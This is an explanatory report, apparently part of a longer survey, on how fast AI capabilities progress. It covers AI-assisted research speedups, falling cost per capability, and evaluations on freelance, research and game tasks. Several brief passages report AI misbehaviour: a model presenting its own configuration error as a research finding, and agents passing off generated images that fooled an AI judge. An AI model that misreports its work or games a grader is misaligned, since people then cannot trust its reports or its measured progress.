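If experiment compute does not change, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Cotra therefore puts the initial speedup of researchers at 4 to 9 times. Applying the same steps to other estimates of the acceleration, with Epoch AI's growth figures, gives:

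| Speedup in overall progress | Speedup needed in compute multipliers | Speedup needed in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3 times |
| 2 times | 2.9 times | 8 times |
| 3 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

METR's uncertainty about the acceleration therefore implies a much larger uncertainty about how much AI speeds up researchers' work. If METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models is right, a threefold speedup in labour would be enough to produce that acceleration.

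The labour figures in the table cover only the start of the acceleration. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to provide increasing help just to hold the new pace. Suppose a company doubles its research staff and quadruples its experiment compute each year. In Cotra's formula, its research input then grows by a factor of √(2 × 4), or about 2.8, each year. Suppose also that this growth just offsets ideas becoming 2.8 times harder to find each year.

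If the company starts finding compute multipliers twice as fast, ideas become 2.8 × 2.8, or about 8, times harder to find each year. Experiment compute still only quadruples, so labour has to grow 16-fold. Hiring doubles labour, and AI has to provide the remaining eightfold increase, on top of the fourfold speedup that started the acceleration. AI would have to make each researcher about 11 times as productive after six months and 32 times as productive after a year.

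In this example, measured progress holds steady at the higher rate even though returns to research effort are diminishing severely. It stays there only while AI's help keeps growing. If that help levelled off at 32 times, progress would gradually fall back towards its original rate, even though every researcher would still be 32 times as productive as before.

Cotra estimates that the current speedup, after several months of acceleration, is about tenfold, though substantially more or less is also plausible. A tenfold speedup means each researcher does ten days of work in one, which helps the company more than giving each researcher nine assistants would. Anthropic staff informally report a benefit of about 12 times.

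The calculation depends heavily on the equal weights. With a weight of 0.7 on labour instead of 0.5, the 2.9-fold speedup in compute multipliers requires only about 4.6 times the labour. With a weight of 0.3, it requires about 35 times. The formula also assumes that additional labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If some ideas can't be tested without a large training run, faster thinking and coding may not double the pace, no matter how much faster they get.

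Two further assumptions are that AI caused essentially all of the doubling and that the relationship between AECI points and effective compute is fixed. If a benchmark gain came partly from training towards the benchmarks, for example, a smaller speedup in the researchers' work could explain it.

Running the calculation backwards gives a rough check on the reported benefits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a poll of 130 research staff that Anthropic published in June 2026, in which the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI. That spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had put the true speedup in labour nearer 1.55 times. On the same growth figures, and before ideas get harder, a 4-fold speedup in labour would raise overall progress to about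 1.5 times its old rate, a 1.55-fold speedup to only 1.1 times, and the 12-fold figure from the autumn to 2.3 times.

The lower estimate for the spring fits Anthropic's claim that people were responsible for the Mythos jump. But it is unclear how reliable the staff figures are. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey at Anthropic and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the wording, and the difficulty of giving calibrated answers to such questions.

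Code output is easier to count. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated that this implies a researcher's total output more than doubled under several standard models, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a strong assumption, since AI can easily produce more code than a task needs, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

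Direct comparisons with people show a smaller change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Better decisions would help most where experiments are scarce, because each experiment would make better use of its compute.

OpenAI provides an outside comparison because its researchers also rely heavily on AI. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools had grown by about 900% since July and code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because a company with nearly equal models should get a nearly equal speedup.

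Experiment numbers would also stay level if chips limit how many experiments a researcher can run, as in Cotra's formula. OpenAI's researchers could still be running better experiments. But OpenAI's main series of models gained only about 12 ECI points a year from August 2025 to July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which has scored higher since then, is too recent to establish a faster trend. So far, the case that AI assistance has doubled a developer's pace rests on one year at one company, and most of the supporting evidence is redacted.

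## Prices and the cost of a given capability

Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizons and Anthropic's AECI all rank models by capability, mostly without accounting for the cost of each answer. Since 2024, reaching a fixed benchmark score has become roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while setting a new record has usually become more expensive. A developer trying to set records can therefore see diminishing returns even as customers pay much less for last year's capability.

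### Three trends in one set of results

A model's score on a task often rises with spending, because more money buys longer reasoning or more attempts. METR (2026), in a July note on measuring ability, therefore describes each model by a curve of score against spending. Here are two imaginary models released a year apart:

| Spending per task | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
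| $0.10 | 40% | 50% |
| $1 | 50% | 60% |
| $10 | 60% | 66% |
| $100 | 60% | 70% |

The cost of scoring 60% fell from $10 to $1, so the score available for $1 rose from 50% to 60%. The best score at any price rose from 60% to 70%, but the cost of achieving it rose from $10 to $100. Whether AI became ten times cheaper or ten times more expensive therefore depends on whether the comparison uses a fixed score or the best score available.

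Most published scores are measured at a single token budget, which evaluators choose for different reasons. METR's time-horizon study gave models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. The UK AI Security Institute capped one set of tests at 2.5 million tokens because models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

The falling cost of a fixed score captures only part of the progress, because new models also do tasks that earlier models could not do at any price, and those tasks have no earlier price to compare against. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with varying budgets. At larger budgets, newer models did better mainly because they solved more kinds of problem and solved them more reliably. They did not consistently use fewer tokens.

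The benefit of extra spending depends on the test. McFadyen and colleagues found that spending more than typical published budgets could raise scores considerably on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and cybersecurity tasks, but much less on a medical benchmark and two software engineering benchmarks.

### Price per token and cost per task

Providers charge by the token, so people often track AI prices in dollars per million tokens. A customer wants a finished task, though, and the cost of that also depends on how much the model writes and how often it fails:

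cost per success = (tokens per attempt × price per token) / chance of success

If a model's price per token halves but it writes ten times as much, each attempt costs five times more. That can still be a bargain. An attempt that costs $1 and works 20% of the time gives an expected cost of $5 per success, while one that costs $2 and works 80% of the time gives $2.50. (This assumes that the customer can recognise a success and try again after a failure.)

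Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a contrasting example from FrontierMath, in which the cost of reaching a given score fell while the price per token rose. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed only about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly nine but the cost fell by a factor of only about three, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost almost three times as much.

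Token prices have fallen too, but more slowly and unevenly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) combined price data on 318 models from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, with Epoch AI's records and other observations going back to 2020. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or falls of 47% and 36% a year. Flagship prices showed no clear fall, which Du attributes to a premium for reasoning. These rates look slow next to a five- or tenfold yearly fall because they don't adjust for capability, and an economy model in 2026 is far better than one in 2024.

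### How quickly a fixed score gets cheaper

Epoch AI estimated "very roughly" in a February 2026 article that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The FrontierMath example is at the low end of that range, since a threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall in a year.

The most detailed measurements come from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, whose figures here are from the March 2026 version. They took the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark, multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, and so got the cost of running the whole benchmark. The prices came from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond, the science test, they had 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted an equation to each benchmark:

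log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Including it holds the score constant, so β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a given score. The main results cover only models that offered a better score or a lower cost than earlier ones, since a customer who cares about this benchmark has no reason to buy the others.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
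|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

The science and maths results clearly show a rapid fall in the price of a given capability. The software result, based on 13 data points, is compatible with anything from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall. This uncertainty matters because many companies spend their AI money on software work.

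Cost fell fastest for the highest scores. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA score, it fell 31-fold a year in the top range and only 1.7-fold in the bottom range. This seems plausible, because the first model to reach a score is often large and inefficient, and most of the easy savings come soon afterwards. A forecaster who applies the early rate for many years will probably overestimate the fall.

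Older estimates of how fast prices fell were much higher. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues cite the underlying study as finding that prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. They think their figures are lower because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models write, leave out the early period when prices fell unusually fast, and include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Epoch AI now considers its older estimate poor evidence, partly because developers may have trained cheap models to do well on the benchmarks it used.

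The best-known expensive record is on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported on a version of OpenAI's o3 that cost about $3,000 per task, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If the cost of the same score had then fallen fivefold a year, it would have been $600 after one year and $120 after two. At tenfold a year, it would have been $300 and then $30. Even $30 is a lot for one puzzle, so a rapid price fall doesn't make every record affordable within a couple of years.

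### Two pairs of models with the same score

Epoch AI's index includes two pairs of OpenAI models in which a later model from the cheaper end of the range matched an older, stronger one. The last two columns show the later model's cost relative to the older one, as the general trend predicts it rather than from OpenAI's prices.

| Older model (ECI) | Later model (ECI) | Time between | Predicted cost at 5 times a year | Predicted cost at 10 times a year |
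|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, April 2025 (146.4) | GPT-5.4 Nano, March 2026 (146.3) | 11 months | 23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 (156.2) | GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 (156.2) | 5 months | 51% | 38% |

A customer's actual saving depends on the length of the answers as well as the price per token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older model of the first pair costs $4 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens on a typical task, or 8 cents. The later model costs $1 per million. If it also uses 20,000 tokens, the task costs 2 cents, a fourfold drop that is just short of the slower trend. If it needs 60,000 tokens to do equally well, the task costs 6 cents, and the customer saves 2 cents instead of 6.

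The matches are also less precise than the decimal places imply. The 90% interval for GPT-5.4 Nano is nearly 4 points wide, which is equivalent to more than three months of frontier progress, and Luna's is nearly 5 points wide. Two models with the same overall score can also have different strengths, so a programmer who uses GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI built for coding, has reason to compare coding results before switching to Luna.

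The second pair is more striking because GPT-5.3 Codex had the highest score on the index when it came out, and the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models matched it five months later. The gap within each generation also shrank, from 10 points between GPT-5.4 and its Nano version to 5 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI may have become better at making small models, or it may just have made the smallest one larger and more expensive, since a product's position in the range doesn't fix its price.

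### Where the savings come from

Developers can lower the cost of a given capability by distilling a large model into a smaller one that needs less computation per token. They can also train a model to reason more briefly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic did this between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Better software makes the same model cheaper to run. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one at a time with the large model. Other methods reduce how much earlier text the model processes for each new token, or compress the stored data about that text.

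Chip performance per dollar has also grown, by 49% a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI, although most of the recent gain came in one burst as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

Finally, competition reduces profit margins. The weights of an open-weight model are free to download, so anyone with suitable chips can offer the model, and its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A company that charges a large markup for its closed model therefore has a few months before customers can get something comparable elsewhere.

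Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate these causes. They attribute the difference between the fall in open-weight prices and the fall across all models to competition, subtract the improvement in hardware, and call what remains algorithmic progress. Multiplying the last three columns gives the total:

| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
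| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |

"Algorithms" here includes distillation and better training data. The figure is about 3 on both tests, which is somewhat reassuring. The competition figures are much less certain because each is the ratio of two uncertain estimates. Open-weight models could also have improved at a different rate for technical reasons.

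Cutting margins can lower prices only until the margin is gone, whereas better chips and algorithms can keep reducing costs for years. Epoch AI expects distillation to have a limit too, because models below some size will be too small to work well as general agents, however good the model they are distilled from. It also warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the measured price falls may overstate the savings on real jobs.

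### Records that cost more each year

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on these three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. For example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

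This suggests that developers achieve part of their progress by spending more per task. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, among the best-value models, the odds of a correct answer on the GPQA science questions grew 3.7-fold a year when cost was ignored and about twofold when it was held fixed. A model that started at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Roughly half of the measured progress on science questions therefore coincided with higher spending.

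This result does not hold across all benchmarks. Holding cost fixed slowed progress by only about 15% in maths and 19% in software. It made no difference for the seven models that set GPQA records, but seven models are too few to separate the effects of cost and date reliably. In maths, a model costing $0.10 could match the performance that had cost $1 about three months earlier.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that maths and software benefited from RL, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. This is a little hard to reconcile with Ord's view, described earlier, that RL helps mostly by making longer reasoning worthwhile. Both could be true if developers first train a model to reason at length and later train it to reach the same answers with shorter reasoning, as Meta reported for Muse Spark.

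Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* makes the strongest case that the growth in METR's time horizons depends on rising spending. If the length of tasks agents can complete triples each year and the cost of doing them also triples, agents stay as competitive with people as they were. If the cost grows faster, the chart shows what agents can do at prices that fewer and fewer customers would pay.

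He therefore calculates an hourly cost by dividing the spending needed to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. His data come from a METR chart of horizon against spending for several models. Each model's hourly cost is lowest at a certain budget, and beyond that, cost rises faster than task length. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest but $13 an hour near its longest tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is also the hourly cost of the human engineers in the chart. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

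Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that real use of agents will increasingly lag behind METR's trend, though he calls the evidence moderate. The chart included few models, and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, which was unusually expensive.

Even with better prices, Ord's calculation would probably overstate hourly costs. The spending in METR's chart is a limit that applies to every task, and a model's horizon depends partly on its successes with tasks well beyond that horizon. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon but sometimes completes eight-hour tasks, which cost $40 each. If the limit is below $40, those successes become failures and the measured horizon drops. Ord's method would divide $40 by two hours to get $20 an hour, although the model did the eight-hour tasks for $5 an hour and may have done the two-hour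 ones for less. His figures therefore don't establish that the cost of a typical successful task is rising relative to human wages.

### How models' costs compare with human labour

In September 2025, METR thought that cost did not yet matter much. That month, METR's David Rein said in an AXRP interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that agents could use up to about 8 million tokens per task. This was enough for a lot of work, such as proposing several actions at each step, reviewing them and picking the best. Even so, using an agent for a long task cost at most a tenth as much as paying a human expert. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive eventually, and thought METR would then need to report cost and success together.

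METR has since developed such a measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. Agents usually do better on budgets below the horizon, and people on budgets above it. METR (2026) tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a further 1% reduction in training time takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents in six expensive attempts, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the starting one when METR retested them. The apparent gains were random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The expenditure horizons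 ranged from $0 to $3,000, even though METR spent more than $10,000.

At METR's rate for human work, $3,000 buys an improvement of a little over 1%, or about one second. Spending more on the agent doesn't help much, perhaps because it can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon runs out of them. The agents' limited ability therefore mattered more than their price on this problem. The newer models were still clearly better than the older ones, which were not worth paying for at any budget.

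Cheaper tokens would not have changed the result much either. Running experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most attempts, so even free tokens would have saved at most about 30% for those attempts. METR thinks its setup was inefficient and that the agents ran more experiments than necessary. It also tested agents working alone, and a person using an agent might do better than either alone. But when a task needs expensive equipment or experiments, AI is only part of the cost.

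The NanoGPT result is compatible with Rein's tenfold saving, because Rein was talking about tasks with a definite end, which an agent either completes or doesn't. An open-ended search for improvements has no such end, so the cost comparison depends on how much improvement the customer wants.

### What falling prices change

The best score can rise only slightly while the capability people can afford rises much more. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at first for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The model's score on that job hasn't changed, but far more customers would probably find it worth the price. According to Epoch AI, models that can run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less, so people can use some of last year's best capability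 without paying a developer for tokens.

Falling prices also limit how long Ord's problem lasts for any one capability. If an agent first does a job at ten times the cost of a person, it becomes competitive after 12 months if prices fall tenfold a year, or after 17 months if they fall fivefold. The lag grows only if each new capability starts out more expensive, relative to human labour, than the last. That is possible, given how fast the cost of setting records has risen, but a customer who can wait about a year avoids most of the expense.

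Lower prices also make repeated attempts cheaper. If a model completes a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. After a tenfold price drop, those ten attempts cost what one used to, so the same budget buys a higher chance of success even if the model has not improved. The user still has to identify a good attempt, so this works well for software with reliable tests and poorly for a legal opinion.

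The same saving applies to training. Morrison and colleagues found that generating attempts took 87% of the energy used to post-train Olmo 3's reasoning version. If better software halved the energy needed for generation, the total would fall to about 57% of its original level, and a developer could do nearly 1.8 times as much RL for the same energy. Distilling last year's model into a smaller one lowers prices for customers, but it doesn't make training a new frontier model cheaper in this way, because the developer still has to generate attempts with the large model itself. Gundlach and colleagues point out that harder tasks and longer reasoning raise the cost of those attempts.

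## Results on work that is harder to grade

Most of the evidence on the pace of progress comes from maths, programming and other work that a program can check. RL with verifiable rewards also suits this work best, so the same trends might not hold for work that a person has to judge, such as designing a building or planning a research project. On such work, models are much further from a professional standard than their benchmark scores suggest. People have graded successive models' work in only a few cases, but in those cases the best scores have risen quickly.

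### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much background as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt with no human help. Epoch AI scored the work by the share of requirements it met, using the requirements it would set for an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI would be happy to hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

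Epoch AI tested six models again in November and graded their work by hand. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI, so the index doesn't predict the 17-point gap between them on Epoch AI's work. It also predicted each company's progress poorly. Between the two rounds, OpenAI's best model gained roughly 5 ECI points but didn't improve on the work, while Anthropic's gained about 8 ECI points and made up half of its shortfall on the work. A forecaster who relied on the ECI would have expected both companies' models to improve, though the tasks and grading may have changed a little between rounds, and 11 tasks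 are too few to give a rate of progress.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that the model saves 65% of the labour. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it, and that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that someone has to catch before the rest of the work is useful.

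In both rounds the models did worst where the work required judgement. In October they were better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments. On the November research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

The average probably understates progress, because Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average can stay level while models automate more work.

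### Freelance projects with human judges

The Remote Labor Index gives a longer record. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and audio. Each includes the client's brief and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the highest rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year.

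ECI scores for three of the models allow a comparison with progress on automatically scored tests. The last column is calculated from the automation rate.

| Model | Release | ECI | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15.8% | 38 |

From GPT-5.2 to Fable 5, the ECI rose by 9.2 points and the odds of passing this hand-graded work grew about sevenfold. According to the curves Epoch AI fits to its benchmarks, the same ECI rise would multiply the odds of success by about seven on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, but only by about two on WeirdML. The odds on the hand-graded work therefore grew about as much as expected on a test where scores respond strongly to general capability.

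That comparison somewhat favors the newer models, because they also had a better setup. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision, and each model had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. These changes may account for some of the rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. They don't explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, because the Center for AI Safety tested both in the same round. Fable 5 did have a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because its tokens cost more. Claude Opus 4.8, which came out weeks before Fable 5, passed 8.3% of projects, so part of the jump to Fable 5's 15.8% reflects a larger and more expensive class of model.

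The low rates also depend on the kind of work. According to an Epoch AI article about automating one researcher's job, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of job tasks from 44 occupations, but passed 2.5% of the freelance projects. Many of those projects require skilled use of design or video software, which agents are still bad at. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in both tests are too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

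Later models can still do the GDPval tasks in fewer turns. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

Other tests of professional work rank the models differently. In early November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, on which the best model scored just 12%. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Epoch AI had put GPT-6.2 Astra well behind Fable 5.2 that month. Buyers would do better to test models on the work they need done than to look for a general ranking.

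### Why an AI judge doesn't solve the problem

If an AI model could grade freelance work reliably, developers could use its verdicts as rewards and apply RL to that work as they do to maths. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge. It opens both versions in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its threshold so that it matched the human pass rate on four earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones:

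| Model | Pass rate from human judges | Pass rate from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

With the AI judge alone, the pass rate would have seemed to grow about sixfold from the earlier models to the newer ones, when it had roughly doubled. A bathroom redesign by GPT-5.5 suggests why the AI judge overstated the gain. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. To catch this, a judge has to open and examine the 3D file, which takes the same software skills that the agents lack.

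The judge did rank the models almost correctly, but that may not be enough for RL. The common recipe needs to know which of one model's attempts at the same project are better than average, and ranking those is harder than ranking whole models. RL would also favour any attempt that fooled the judge, so faked pictures could become more common with training. Epoch AI found a related problem in its November test, where the models rated their own output above better work by people.

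Results on research are similarly mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. A program could measure the improvement, yet the best agents achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This first version of the test compares agents with only one human technique, so their results would look weak if that technique were unusually good.

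Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention other analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Progress may plausibly lag in choosing good questions, because this is one of the hardest parts of research to train with a verifiable reward. Researchers would have to repeat these tests on successive models to show that it does.

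### Learning a board game by playing it

Some work is hard to train for because nobody knows in advance what it will involve, so employees learn it on the job. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game that is unlikely to have appeared in models' training data. The model plays the same opening part of the game repeatedly, takes notes, and tries to do well in its last few playthroughs. A program keeps the score, out of 21 objectives.

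At first, models did not improve with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that scores stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Scores had improved modestly over the previous year, but only because newer models started from a higher level. The models kept making the same tactical mistakes, taking 2.1 points of damage per round versus 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play, and tried few of the available strategies. Epoch AI interpreted this as evidence that models remained limited by what they had trained on.

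Within three months, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, as Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October. The best human player had used the same trick. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure skill at the whole game.

The better measure of learning is how many more objectives a model achieves with ten playthroughs than with two. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, this difference was zero or negative for the models tested by July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra playthroughs in one setting, and other frontier models were gaining two or three. An independent audit had argued that the setup held the models back, for example by compressing their earlier context without warning. Epoch AI fixed a bug and clarified the instructions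 but rejected most of the audit's suggestions, so easier conditions are unlikely to account for the whole change.

This evidence comes from one game, and researchers have few other results to compare it with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues wrote in *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026) that no high-quality benchmark for learning from experience existed before theirs. Still, it was clear by the autumn that the July result was not a lasting limit.

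### Low scores and sudden jumps

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

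OpenAI's models scored even higher on a setup adapted for them, with GPT-6 Astra reaching 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%. Willison explains that the adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $19,000 on this setup and $26,000 on the standard one. The adapted run also used a lower effort setting, according to EconoTimes (2026). Most of the shortfall on the standard setup therefore came from losing memory between requests rather than from missing ability.

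Few people could have forecast this rise from the March scores. The best ECI score went up by around 15 points between March and November. On the S-shaped curve behind the index, a gain of that size would take a model from 1% to about 3% on a benchmark with WeirdML's gentle slope, or to about 20% on one with the steep slope of the original ARC-AGI, but the actual result was 70% or more.

Models with scores near zero can also differ greatly in capability. On the original ARC-AGI's curve, a model that scores 0.1% and one that scores 0.9% would both count as "under 1%", but they are more than 10 ECI points apart. Even at the pace of March to November, that is more than five months of progress. A very low score is good evidence that models can't do something yet, but it gives almost no information about how long that will last.

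Low scores do not always jump like this. The odds of success on ARC-AGI-3 grew more than 200-fold in eight months, compared with about sevenfold in six months on the freelance projects. This is probably in part because the puzzles have a lot in common, so a model that learns to explore an unfamiliar environment improves on all of them. Freelance projects such as a jewellery design and an animated advertisement need different skills and can fail for different reasons. Developers also have more reason to train for a famous benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, and its automatic scoring makes that much easier.

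Partial credit makes low scores more useful. Fable 5.2 completed none of Epoch AI's tasks to an employee's standard, but it scored 82% on the individual requirements, which shows that it was getting close. Epoch AI also tests models on the video game Slay the Spire, where difficulty levels are useful in a similar way. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty they still win at most 20%, while top human players win about 85%.

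### Why more code need not mean more software

If models have improved this much, their users should get more done. Programmers are the easiest group to study because their tools record so much of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

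This is encouraging, though developers told to submit more pull requests may do so partly by making each one smaller. The steady rate of reversals suggests that they didn't reach the target by submitting broken code, but it can't show whether the extra changes were worth making.

AI's gains in software development shrink at the stages closer to the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

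One reading is that much of the extra code was of little value. But the same figures could arise even if all of it was good, because writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose that coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and that people still do the rest, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it, at their old speed. An increase of 180% makes coding 2.8 times as fast:

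time per release = 64% + 36% / 2.8 ≈ 77% of the old time

The team can then make about 30% more releases. If a much better model made coding instantaneous, the increase would still be only 56%. Such a team gets sharply diminishing returns from better coding models, even if the models improve faster than ever.

Review can be a stricter limit than this. If a team's reviewers are already checking as many changes as they can, say 100 a week, a model that lets programmers write 300 adds nothing to the finished product until the firm hires reviewers, trusts AI to review, or accepts more risk. Demand is a limit after release, because people have only so much time to use software, and twice as many apps won't bring twice as many downloads. A firm that has enough software may also use better models to employ fewer programmers, and its output then stays flat however much the models improve.

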